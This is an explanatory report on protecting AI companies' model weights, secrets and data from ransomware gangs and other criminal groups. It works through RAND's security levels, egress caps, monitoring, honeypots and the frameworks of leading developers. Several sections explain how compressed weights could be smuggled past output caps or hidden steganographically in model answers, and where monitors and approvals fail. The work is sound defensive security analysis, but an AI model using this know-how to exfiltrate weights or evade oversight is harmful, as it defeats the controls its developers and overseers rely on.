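# Defending AI Companies Against Ransomware Gangs and Other Criminal Groups

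## Criminal groups, AI companies and the five security levels

Organised criminals can make money from the data and equipment held by companies that develop or host artificial intelligence. They break into these companies to extort them, to resell access to their models and, potentially, to steal the models themselves. The usual standard for defence against such groups is "security level 3" (SL3), the third of five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). RAND defines SL3 as a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. Insider threats are people who misuse their legitimate access, willingly or under pressure.

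### What an AI company holds

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned during training. RAND concentrated on the weights because they embody the whole cost of training, which published estimates put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and, RAND estimated in 2024, needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and the computing power to run it, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Thiergart (2025) said in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

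Source code and research are smaller and harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examined the techniques and design know-how behind AI models. This knowledge is held in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and an employee can reveal it in conversation. A gang that lacks the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training recipe can still sell it to someone who has them. Stolen code does get offered for sale. In September 2026, sellers were offering code from the French developer Mistral, as Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*.

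Criminals took customer data, including account details, invoices and datasets, from the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in October 2026, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. They also took secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program use a system. AI companies tend to hold their customers' secrets as well as their own. Arghire (2026) wrote in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers were harvesting tokens for AI services from several technology firms that autumn.

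A stolen secret often gives criminals access to expensive computing power, which they can use or resell by the hour. LLMjacking is the use or resale of someone else's paid access to AI models through stolen secrets or exposed systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for these credentials. Thieves run their own AI workloads on the victim's account or set up proxy services, and the bill can reach $100,000 within minutes, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

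Names, job titles and phone numbers from staff records help a caller pass for a colleague, and home addresses help a gang frighten executives. Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, described an extortion group that harassed executives' children and "swatted" the executives. Swatting means reporting a fake bomb threat or hostage-taking so that armed police rush to the victim's address.

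These assets differ greatly in how easily a thief can carry them off. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which RAND counts as an advantage for the defender because a large copy is easier to notice or block. The defender has no such advantage with a secret, which is only a line of text.

### How organised cybercrime divides its labour

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that the attacker can charge for the key. In *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) divide an attack into tasks that different people can perform and sell to one another.

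The chain starts with malware suppliers, who rent out "stealers" for hundreds to thousands of dollars a month. These programs collect saved passwords and browser cookies from infected computers. Data sellers offer the stolen logins in online marketplaces, typically for under $100 each, and charge more for fresh data than for passwords from old breaches. Access brokers buy these logins in bulk or scan the internet for vulnerable machines. They test which ones let them in, pick out those that belong to businesses, look up each company's size and value in commercial databases, and sell the best access for thousands of dollars.

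The buyer is often an affiliate of a ransomware-as-a-service group. The group supplies the malware, a web portal, a negotiation channel and a leak site for publishing the data of victims who refuse to pay. The affiliate obtains the access, carries out the attack and gives the group a share of the ransom. The group's share was about 45% until shortly before the NCSC and NCA wrote, and competition has since driven it down. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of internet crime, reports that affiliates of Qilin, a dominant service in 2025, keep 80–85% of the ransom.

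Other specialists help collect the ransom, and some negotiate with the victim. In August 2025 the group DragonForce announced that it would analyse data stolen by an affiliate and write call scripts and draft letters to pressure the victim, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom. Launderers then move the cryptocurrency in small amounts through a series of exchanges to make it harder to trace.

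Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, many of them short-lived and run by overlapping sets of people. Almost anyone can join a public affiliate programme. Semi-closed groups recruit more carefully, and closed groups such as Cl0p write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. Cl0p is known for exploiting zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not fixed, which is unusual among criminals. The NCSC and NCA observed that zero-days are expensive and that many companies leave old flaws unrepaired.

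Most criminals gain access to many companies and only then select those likely to pay, so an AI company can become a victim even if nobody set out to attack one. Even so, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that high technology was the most frequently targeted sector in the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, with 17% of cases compared with 14.6% for finance. These shares partly reflect who hires Mandiant.

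The best-known ransomware services are Russian-speaking, and they behave somewhat like firms. The group behind Conti, now defunct, paid most of its operators a salary plus commission. Such a service needs a reputation for keeping its word, because victims pay only if they expect a working decryption key and affiliates join only if they expect to receive their share.

The loose English-speaking crews developed differently. Europol describes an alleged alliance, Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, that emerged in August 2025 from three hacking collectives, Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and LAPSUS$. Their members are known for deceiving staff, recruiting insiders and stealing data from large companies. Allison Nixon, research director at the security consultancy Unit 221B, told Krebs on Security that the alliance's known members all come from "The Com", a network of chat communities on Discord and Telegram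 where feuds and betrayals are routine. They mostly charge victims for a promise to delete stolen data. Victims can't verify that every copy is gone, whereas they can test a decryption key, and Nixon argues that this group's promises are worthless. She is not a neutral observer, because the group has spent months threatening her, but Europol also notes reports that its harassment may continue after payment.

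The two criminal communities do business with each other. In 2023, Scattered Spider members claimed to have supplied access to British and American corporations through the ransomware service ALPHV/BlackCat.

### The stages of an intrusion

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw (32%), followed by voice phishing (11%), in which a caller tricks an employee into granting access. Email phishing had fallen to 6%. In ransomware cases, the most common route was "prior compromise", meaning that someone else had already broken in and passed the access on. It accounted for 30% of those cases, double the share a year earlier.

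According to Kutscher, the median time between the first group's break-in and its hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. A security team that once had a working day to act on a minor malware alert may now have no time at all. Such hand-offs still appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

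Intruders rarely start out where the valuable data is, so they next widen their access by finding more secrets, taking over accounts with greater powers and moving from machine to machine. Affiliates often do this with ordinary administrators' tools, which defenders cannot simply ban. Some intruders break into a software supplier, take the secrets it holds for its customers and use them to enter the customers' systems. This is one form of supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software, services or contractors the target relies on.

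The intruder then steals whatever data might bring in money or help pressure the victim. Ransomware crews may also delete backups and attack the systems that manage logins and virtual machines, so that the victim cannot rebuild without paying. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders spent a median of 14 days inside before anyone detected them.

The demand comes last, and many victims learn of the intrusion only then. Early ransomware gangs charged for unlocking files. Companies have since become better at restoring lost data, and Europol finds that gangs have shifted their emphasis to data extortion, which means demanding payment to keep stolen data private, with or without encrypting the victim's files. Gangs may also flood the victim's website with traffic to knock it offline, and phone its staff. Some warn of fines from privacy regulators, but the NCSC and NCA note that this argument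 is weak, because a company that pays the gang can still be fined for failing to protect the data.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

To define its five security levels (SLs), RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. The experts then helped estimate how feasible each method was for attackers of different strengths. RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) and matches each category with an SL intended to defeat it.

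| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Matching level of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely thwarts most opportunistic professional attacks |
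| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, leading state-backed groups | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4: likely thwarts most of these groups' standard operations |
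| OC5, top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also put in place everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND adds many measures at SL3, including multiparty authorisation, which requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action.

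The figures describe a single operation rather than the organisation behind it. A skilled gang making an untargeted sweep of the internet counts as OC2, but the same gang counts as OC3 once it spends months on one company. Since the NCSC and NCA found that most break-ins begin opportunistically, much everyday ransomware belongs in OC2, and a company at SL2 should repel most of it. RAND treats the category names as examples and gives the definitions precedence, so an operation with 100 people and state protection would exceed what SL3 covers, even if everyone involved were a criminal. Money alone is a poor guide to an operation's strength, because $1 million buys a lot in a market where access to a company costs thousands.

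"Likely" is a weaker word than it may seem, because RAND's feasibility scores concern one operation at a time. RAND cautioned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. For illustration, if 20 gangs each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would get in would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

OC3 is the most mixed category. It includes famous hacking gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, who have little in common in motive or method. RAND groups them because a robust defence against any of them costs roughly the same. The measures overlap only partly, so the SL3 benchmark combines those needed against all of them. An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop or login is also hard to distinguish from an insider on the company's systems, so limits on what any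 one employee can do with the weights hinder both. SL2's threat model, by contrast, excludes insiders.

The grouping doesn't account well for a gang that recruits an employee, which has both skills and access. RAND describes an outside team with skills but no access, and an insider with access but few resources.

RAND also limited the scope of its 2024 report to the theft of weights. It left out the confidentiality of source code and training data, though it called this important, as well as attacks that disrupt a service and the misuse of legitimate access to models. The benchmarks do include measures for the wider company network, mostly because an intruder may cross it to reach the weights. RAND presents the benchmarks as guidance for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly fills the gap with five parallel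 levels for research know-how. A company may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, so saying that it "is at level three" means little unless one also specifies what it is protecting.

Some people consider SL3 adequate if a company actually implements it, because the controls would keep the weights from a ten-person team or a rogue employee. Others accept the standard but doubt that companies meet it. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind. That estimate was informal and is now a year and a half old. Other critics object that SL3 focuses on the weights. Criminals can make money from customer data, secrets and computing power, or by intimidating executives, without going near the weights, so a company could meet SL3 for its weights and still face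 a ransom demand.

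## The case that level three keeps model weights from criminals

A gang that wants a company's weights has to break in, find a machine that holds them and copy out a file of a terabyte or more. RAND designed SL3 on the assumption that some attackers will get in, because they are insiders, have a zero-day exploit or have studied the system for longer than its developers have. Most of SL3's controls on weights therefore limit what an intruder can do once inside. That is the best argument for SL3 as a defence against criminals, since a large company can't expect to keep every gang out of every laptop.

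RAND's experts scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned defences against each method to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3, so a company needs no specific defence against them until SL4. Some experts wanted SL3 slightly stricter and others slightly looser, and the most optimistic thought its controls would stop any attacker, including states.

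### Few copies and no direct access

At SL2, researchers may copy weights from one internal server to another, as long as every copy meets the same security rules. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees can't freely make more copies. The machines that store the weights or their encryption keys don't run less secure applications, and the company doesn't share these machines with a cloud provider's other customers. Every route to them from a public area passes through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards search the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month.

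RAND's level three also bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. A criminal who takes over a researcher's laptop then gains only the researcher's limited access. Staff can still work with the weights through restricted functions, on a server with capped output, or inside an isolated network.

A restricted function does one job and returns one kind of result. Customers, for example, send text to a model and get tokens back. Researchers who fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further, need more, and RAND suggests giving them two functions, neither of which returns weights. One accepts text in numerical form and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other accepts gradients, which are numbers describing how that output should change, and returns the matching gradients for the input.

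The security team has to review every such function, because some that look harmless expose all the weights. If a function returns a single weight by its position in the file, a thief can copy the whole file by calling it repeatedly. An engineer can also extract the weights from a function that runs the model and scores the result by any formula the user supplies.

In an isolated network, engineers can use the weights however they like and produce unlimited output, since none of it leaves the room. The computers have no outside connections, their USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled, and security staff stop storage devices at the door. The method relies on the fact that a person can carry away very little in memory or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible research but expensive and hard to extend to many people.

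When a company needs another full copy of the weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, several people must approve that copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. These rules are a burden. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings violates the rules because it needs full access to the weights.

The restrictions also don't fully protect the machines that run the model. The weights sit unencrypted in memory while a chip is using them, so an intruder who fully controls the machine may be able to read them. Confidential computing would reduce this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed area of the chip that runs nothing but approved code. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported it, but the technology wasn't ready for production in 2024 and appears only in SL4. The work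 was still to be done in July 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked it fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

### How long a theft would take

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. The cap works equally well against a stolen password and an unforeseen flaw, provided the intruder can't switch it off.

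In RAND's version, researchers can upload data and run any code on a server that holds the weights, but all results come back through a channel with a data cap. As an example, RAND gives a cap of 1% of the size of the weights per year for all users combined. It also mentions a channel limited to 400 KB an hour, and a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts receiving that quota.

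If a model's weights take up 1 TB, or 1,000 GB, a single account that uses its whole quota of 1 GB a month to steal them needs 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Fifty colluding accounts need 20 months. An OC3 operation lasts only several months by definition, and after 20 months the developer has probably released a better model.

But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. If the developer stores each weight as a 16-bit number, a 4-bit version takes up only 250 GB and still performs decently. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", in which only some parts of the network handle any given token, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory. This tenfold reduction already includes the effect of 4-bit storage, so it brings the terabyte down to 100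 GB.

Compression may be able to shrink models even further than that. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) pointed out that ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, whereas a thief can repair the model afterwards. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a small codebook of typical values, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. A small model, Qwen2-1.5B, shrank about sixteenfold and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The repair used 1 billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the original training data.

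The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight scored 48.5% on the same test, where guessing gives 25%, though its repair used only 50 million tokens. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, which is above their headline range of 16-fold to 100-fold. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, which does not show that the model still works.

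The table applies these discounts to a 1 TB model. The last column assumes that the company limits everyone's combined total to 10 GB a year, which is 1% of the full file.

| What the thief needs to carry off | One account, 1 GB a month | Fifty accounts, 50 GB a month | All users capped at 10 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1,000 GB | 83 years | 20 months | 100 years |
| 4-bit weights, 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months | 25 years |
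| RAND's tenfold discount, 100 GB | 8 years | 2 months | 10 years |
| Sixteenfold compression, 62.5 GB | 5 years | 5 to 6 weeks | 6 years |
| Hundredfold compression, 10 GB | 10 months | 6 days | 1 year |

Stealing the weights through one compromised researcher's account would take too long for a gang in almost every row of the table. Fifty accounts would be fast enough once the thief compressed the file, which is possible inside the server because researchers may run any code there. Few gangs could recruit or deceive fifty researchers, but a gang that took over the company's login system might control all their accounts at once.

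RAND's example figures are not fully consistent. A quota of 1 GB a month allows 12 GB a year, which exceeds the 1% ceiling of 10 GB for a 1 TB model. Fifty accounts with that quota allow 600 GB a year, sixty times the ceiling. The channel of 400 KB an hour stays under the ceiling, at 3.5 GB a year. It carries about 900 bits a second, not the 100 that RAND states, although the lower figure may be meant as the speed at which a researcher can read. The figures are illustrations rather than requirements, but a company that adopted the quota and the number of accounts would have a far weaker defence than one that enforced the ceiling.

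Applying the discount to the ceiling as well makes the cap very tight. If the company assumes a useful size of 100 GB, a 1% cap is 1 GB a year for everyone combined. Divided among 50 researchers, that is about 55 KB each per day, or roughly 9,000 words of plain text. Someone who reads a model's answers and a few test scores could work within this limit, but someone who needs to download large tables of the model's internal values would have to use the isolated network.

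RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some described them as an extremely useful form of prevention that need not significantly restrict legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. On theft, the arithmetic supports the first group, as long as the company caps total output and not just the output of each account. How much the limits restrict research depends on how much of it can make do with short answers. RAND warns that the method may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous, because a small file can be extracted even under a tight limit.

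SL3 does not specify how a company enforces the cap, and requires it only for this one kind of access. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware limits on every connection, such as cables with limited bandwidth. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also relies on hardware limits, so that the cap holds even when nobody detects the theft. At SL3, software may do the counting, so the company has to stop an intruder from changing that software.

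### Approvals, alarms and decoys

RAND limits the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 may run code behind the output cap, up to 50 may use the isolated network, and up to 20 may copy the weights. These caps don't apply to people who only send prompts to the model. Staff have to renew their permissions from time to time.

The experts disagreed about these numbers too. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company sharply cuts the number of authorised people, for instance to the low tens. Others said this was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that well-designed restrictions on access make the number less important. This is convincing for the group of 100, since a gang that steals one of their logins gets only a capped channel. It doesn't apply to the 20 who can make full copies, because each additional person adds to the danger.

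Multiparty authorisation prevents even these 20 from acting alone. The same rule covers changes to sensitive code, including the software that controls access to the weights, so a gang with one stolen login can't raise its own output limit. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example by forcing a change through. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect. A gang that controlled two employees' devices might still propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. RAND addresses this case directly only at SL4, where every such change must wait at least 24 hours.

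Slowing a theft is most useful if the defender is monitoring for it. In Brown and colleagues' formula, a thief who needs *T* days and has the same chance *p* of being noticed each day has a (1 − *p*)^*T* chance of finishing undetected. With an invented *p* of 1%, a theft lasting 180 days succeeds about 16% of the time. Compressing the file sixteenfold shortens the theft to 11 days and raises the chance of success to 89%. A cap that is too loose therefore also makes the theft less likely to be detected.

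At SL3, monitoring software looks for sudden increases in outgoing data, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that isn't readable text. It adds up activity both across each user's sessions and across users, to catch an attacker who spreads the work over many small sessions or fake accounts. Staff examine samples by hand. They also compare the software that protects the weights with a trusted master copy, since any difference may indicate tampering.

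RAND also includes honeypots, decoys that set off an alarm when someone accesses them. A company might leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use. Few employees know where the decoys are, so a rogue insider can't easily avoid them. RAND notes that many experts consider honeypots ineffective, and the case for SL3 doesn't depend on them. A decoy catches only intruders who look around, and a gang with inside help may know exactly where the real files are.

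RAND calls for a security team to run these measures, with at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, so the 5% applies to companies with more than 480 employees. At least one member should have taken part in, or defended against, operations by capable state hackers. SL3 also requires rules for suppliers, a programme against insider threats and deadlines for installing updates.

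The company then pays a first-rate outside team to attack it. In this exercise, called white-box red-teaming, the testers see the design and code in advance. They also receive employee credentials, so they can act as insiders, and any other access they request to test other parts of the system. This makes the exercise much harder to defend against than a typical criminal attack, because a gang usually has to obtain all this for itself. Passing is therefore better evidence of a company's security than completing a checklist.

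### Answers to customers

No company that sells access to a model can limit its total output to 1% of the weights a year. Data centres that serve customers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, and customers receive their answers through a restricted function rather than the capped channel. An intruder who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and send them to accounts the gang has opened.

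Brown and colleagues modelled this kind of theft. The time needed is the size of the compressed file divided by how much data the thief can hide each day. That daily amount depends on the number of accounts, the output per account and the share of that output that can carry hidden data. For a model like GPT-4, they found that compression could reduce the time from months to days. They assumed the thief had already broken into the server and reached the unencrypted weights, so their result concerns only the last stage of an attack. The restrictions on access and code changes are meant to stop a gang before that stage.

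A possible defence is to check the model's answers for hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, using a number called a seed, so anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get almost the same answer. A separate, trusted server can therefore repeat the calculation and flag tokens that the model was unlikely to have chosen. Small numerical differences between computers cause some innocent variation, and a thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide the data within that variation.

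In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues' method left a thief with less than 0.5% of the original capacity to smuggle out data. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the model to one-sixteenth of its size would cut that to about two weeks. The researchers present the method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4, so SL3 doesn't require it.

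A company could also reduce its traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* observes that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a company can tighten its cap without cutting off customers. The paper proposes that the most capable models give only very short answers to a weaker model, which would then write the full text for the customer. A thief would have to get the weights out through those short answers.

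### One company's controls since 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put similar ideas into practice. In May 2025, Anthropic began applying its own ASL-3 Security Standard with the release of its Claude Opus 4 model. The standard aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as hackers working for states when they use broad, untargeted methods.

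Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. Employees who need access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. Binary allowlisting lets only pre-approved programs run on employees' computers. This should stop much of the password-stealing malware that supplies the criminal market, although Anthropic says only that it blocks "less sophisticated" malware when combined with other monitoring. About 5.2% of staff worked in security or closely related jobs, just above RAND's figure.

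In its announcement, Anthropic said that other security-conscious organisations already used many of these measures, but that egress limits were more specific to protecting weights. It called its own limits preliminary and expected eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed. While working on the limits, the company had already had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which made suspicious transfers easier to spot.

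By February 2026, Anthropic had listed ten main controls in a report on the risks from its models. Several make stolen logins, which gangs can buy cheaply, less useful. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights. Staff with special privileges on the cloud systems have to log in again every hour. The systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a gang that had bought a working token would still need access to one of those networks to carry them out.

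In its February description of egress limits, Anthropic says only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It gives no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation in the table for Anthropic's models. A blog post on the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company again listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six, without revealing which six. The secrecy is reasonable, since the caveats would help an attacker, but it leaves the public with little evidence of how well the controls work.

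Work on checking the answers sent to customers has moved further. In its security roadmap, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. The company had also started adding digital signatures to all token traffic inside its systems, and these had caught one rare and harmless error. This work goes beyond what RAND lists for SL3. Keri Warr, one of the researchers on Rinberg and Karvonen's paper, works at Anthropic.

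Anthropic's standard covers fewer insiders than SL3. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that the standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders". The term includes anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. RAND's access restrictions are designed to control these employees. Anthropic still applies the two-person rule to them, but doesn't claim that its standard would stop them. The standard also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. Against an ordinary gang working from outside, the two standards have similar aims.

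### The odds over many attempts

RAND doesn't put a number on the "likely" in SL3's definition. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the invented rate used earlier, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one breach. To keep the combined risk at 5%, a company would have to limit each attempt's chance of success to about 0.26%, or 1 in 390.

SL3's requirement for two independent security layers matters most here. Each layer should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each one separately, and RAND counts the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of defeating each layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Over twenty attempts, the risk of at least one theft falls from 64% with one layer to about 5% with two.

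The benefit depends on the layers having no weakness in common. If an administrator's login controls both the output cap and the approval system, a gang that steals it defeats both. If 1 attempt in 100 finds a shared weakness like this, the risk over twenty attempts rises from 5% to about 22%. A company may therefore gain more from removing a shared weakness than from strengthening either layer.

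The attempts may not be independent either. Gangs buy the same tools and look for the same flaws, so if one fails, the others may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where a single unknown weakness decides all twenty attempts, the risk stays at 5% instead of reaching 64%. But gangs that sell each other information can learn from a failed attempt, and so can the defender if the monitoring works.

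The number of serious attempts matters as much as the success rate, but nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. Most criminals look for easy victims, so few may be willing to spend months and up to $1 million on one company's weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that stealing weights will become more tempting as companies close off other ways of copying a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on its answers. The report also says that Anthropic's systems are becoming harder to defend as the company adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

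## Whether AI companies reach level three

Outsiders have little direct evidence of whether AI companies have put in place the SL3 controls that protect model weights. They can read the companies' safety frameworks, which explain how developers will handle severe risks from their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI revised their frameworks or issued new ones in 2026. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly, but it recommends SL3 for only one kind of danger.

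### What the developers promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous ability a model might acquire. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for the three abilities that concern misuse: helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, assisting highly damaging cyberattacks, and manipulating people on a large scale. This level, the company's own addition to RAND's scale, consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, a team for insider risks and testers who imitate skilled hackers. The framework recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 for models that could replace any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost.

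This is stricter than Google DeepMind's earlier policy. A member of the research organisation GovAI pointed out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that previous versions recommended only SL2 against misuse. But the new level may still lack the controls that best protect weights from a gang. Google DeepMind says SL3 may add to level 2+ measures such as preventing employees from acting alone and stopping data from leaving.

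Google DeepMind stops short of SL3 for weapons because, it argues, the people who would gain most from a model that could help build them have low to medium resources and are therefore "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat at the level of OC3 groups". This assumes that whoever steals the model will also use it. A skilled gang with no interest in weapons could steal the weights and sell them to someone who wants to build one, much as access brokers sell logins to ransomware crews. For cyberattacks, the company argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm from a stolen model, so the benefit of stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation.

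The company follows RAND's goals but not its list of concrete measures. It may accept security below these levels if other developers secure similar models to the same lower standard, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It also says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum.

Anthropic made a more direct promise about criminals in 2025. Its policy at the time required it to check that it was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights" before deploying a model that needed the ASL-3 Security Standard. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for more capable models would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. Its example was preventing states from misusing models,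 so this reasoning doesn't justify weaker protection against gangs. The new policy relies on roadmaps with detailed safety goals and on regular Risk Reports.

xAI (2026) promises to maintain a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it means to stop, including sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored hackers. That is a broad list, but xAI does not set out the goal itself in its framework, so readers can't tell how much protection it intends against each. The company says that it encrypts weights, restricts access by role and monitors for unauthorised transfers. It bases its security on NIST 800-171, an American government standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information.

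OpenAI describes its controls in more detail but is less specific about which attackers they should stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, lists encryption, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access to weights, and screening for employees and contractors. Several of these resemble SL3 controls. But the security section specifies no outside attacker or RAND level, so it does not commit OpenAI to withstanding a criminal syndicate. A company could apply every listed measure and still set its limits too loosely to stop one.

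OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a more general rule. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could contribute to severe harm, until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the policy.

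Meta's commitments depend on how dangerous a model is. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to "heightened access controls" on the weights of any model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. For the most dangerous category, Meta says it will prevent theft and tampering only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The table of these commitments specifies no RAND level or attacker. Meta does promise to describe how it protects weights against external or internal threats in a report on each major model.

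### What outside assessors have found

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, said that no company was meeting SL3. This is weak evidence about the present. The paper came out in July 2025 but dates from September 2024, before Anthropic introduced its stronger standard. Belfield also made the claim in a single sentence, without supporting evidence.

Thiergart, who was in regular contact with the companies, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Any company where this was true had not reached SL3, which confines weights to a few centrally managed places. She did not name the companies, and she stressed that none of this was public.

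The nonprofit SaferAI published a more systematic assessment in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. For the security measures themselves, Amazon scored 74%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10% and xAI 0%. Amazon did best because it described its infrastructure over nearly three pages and specified its encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

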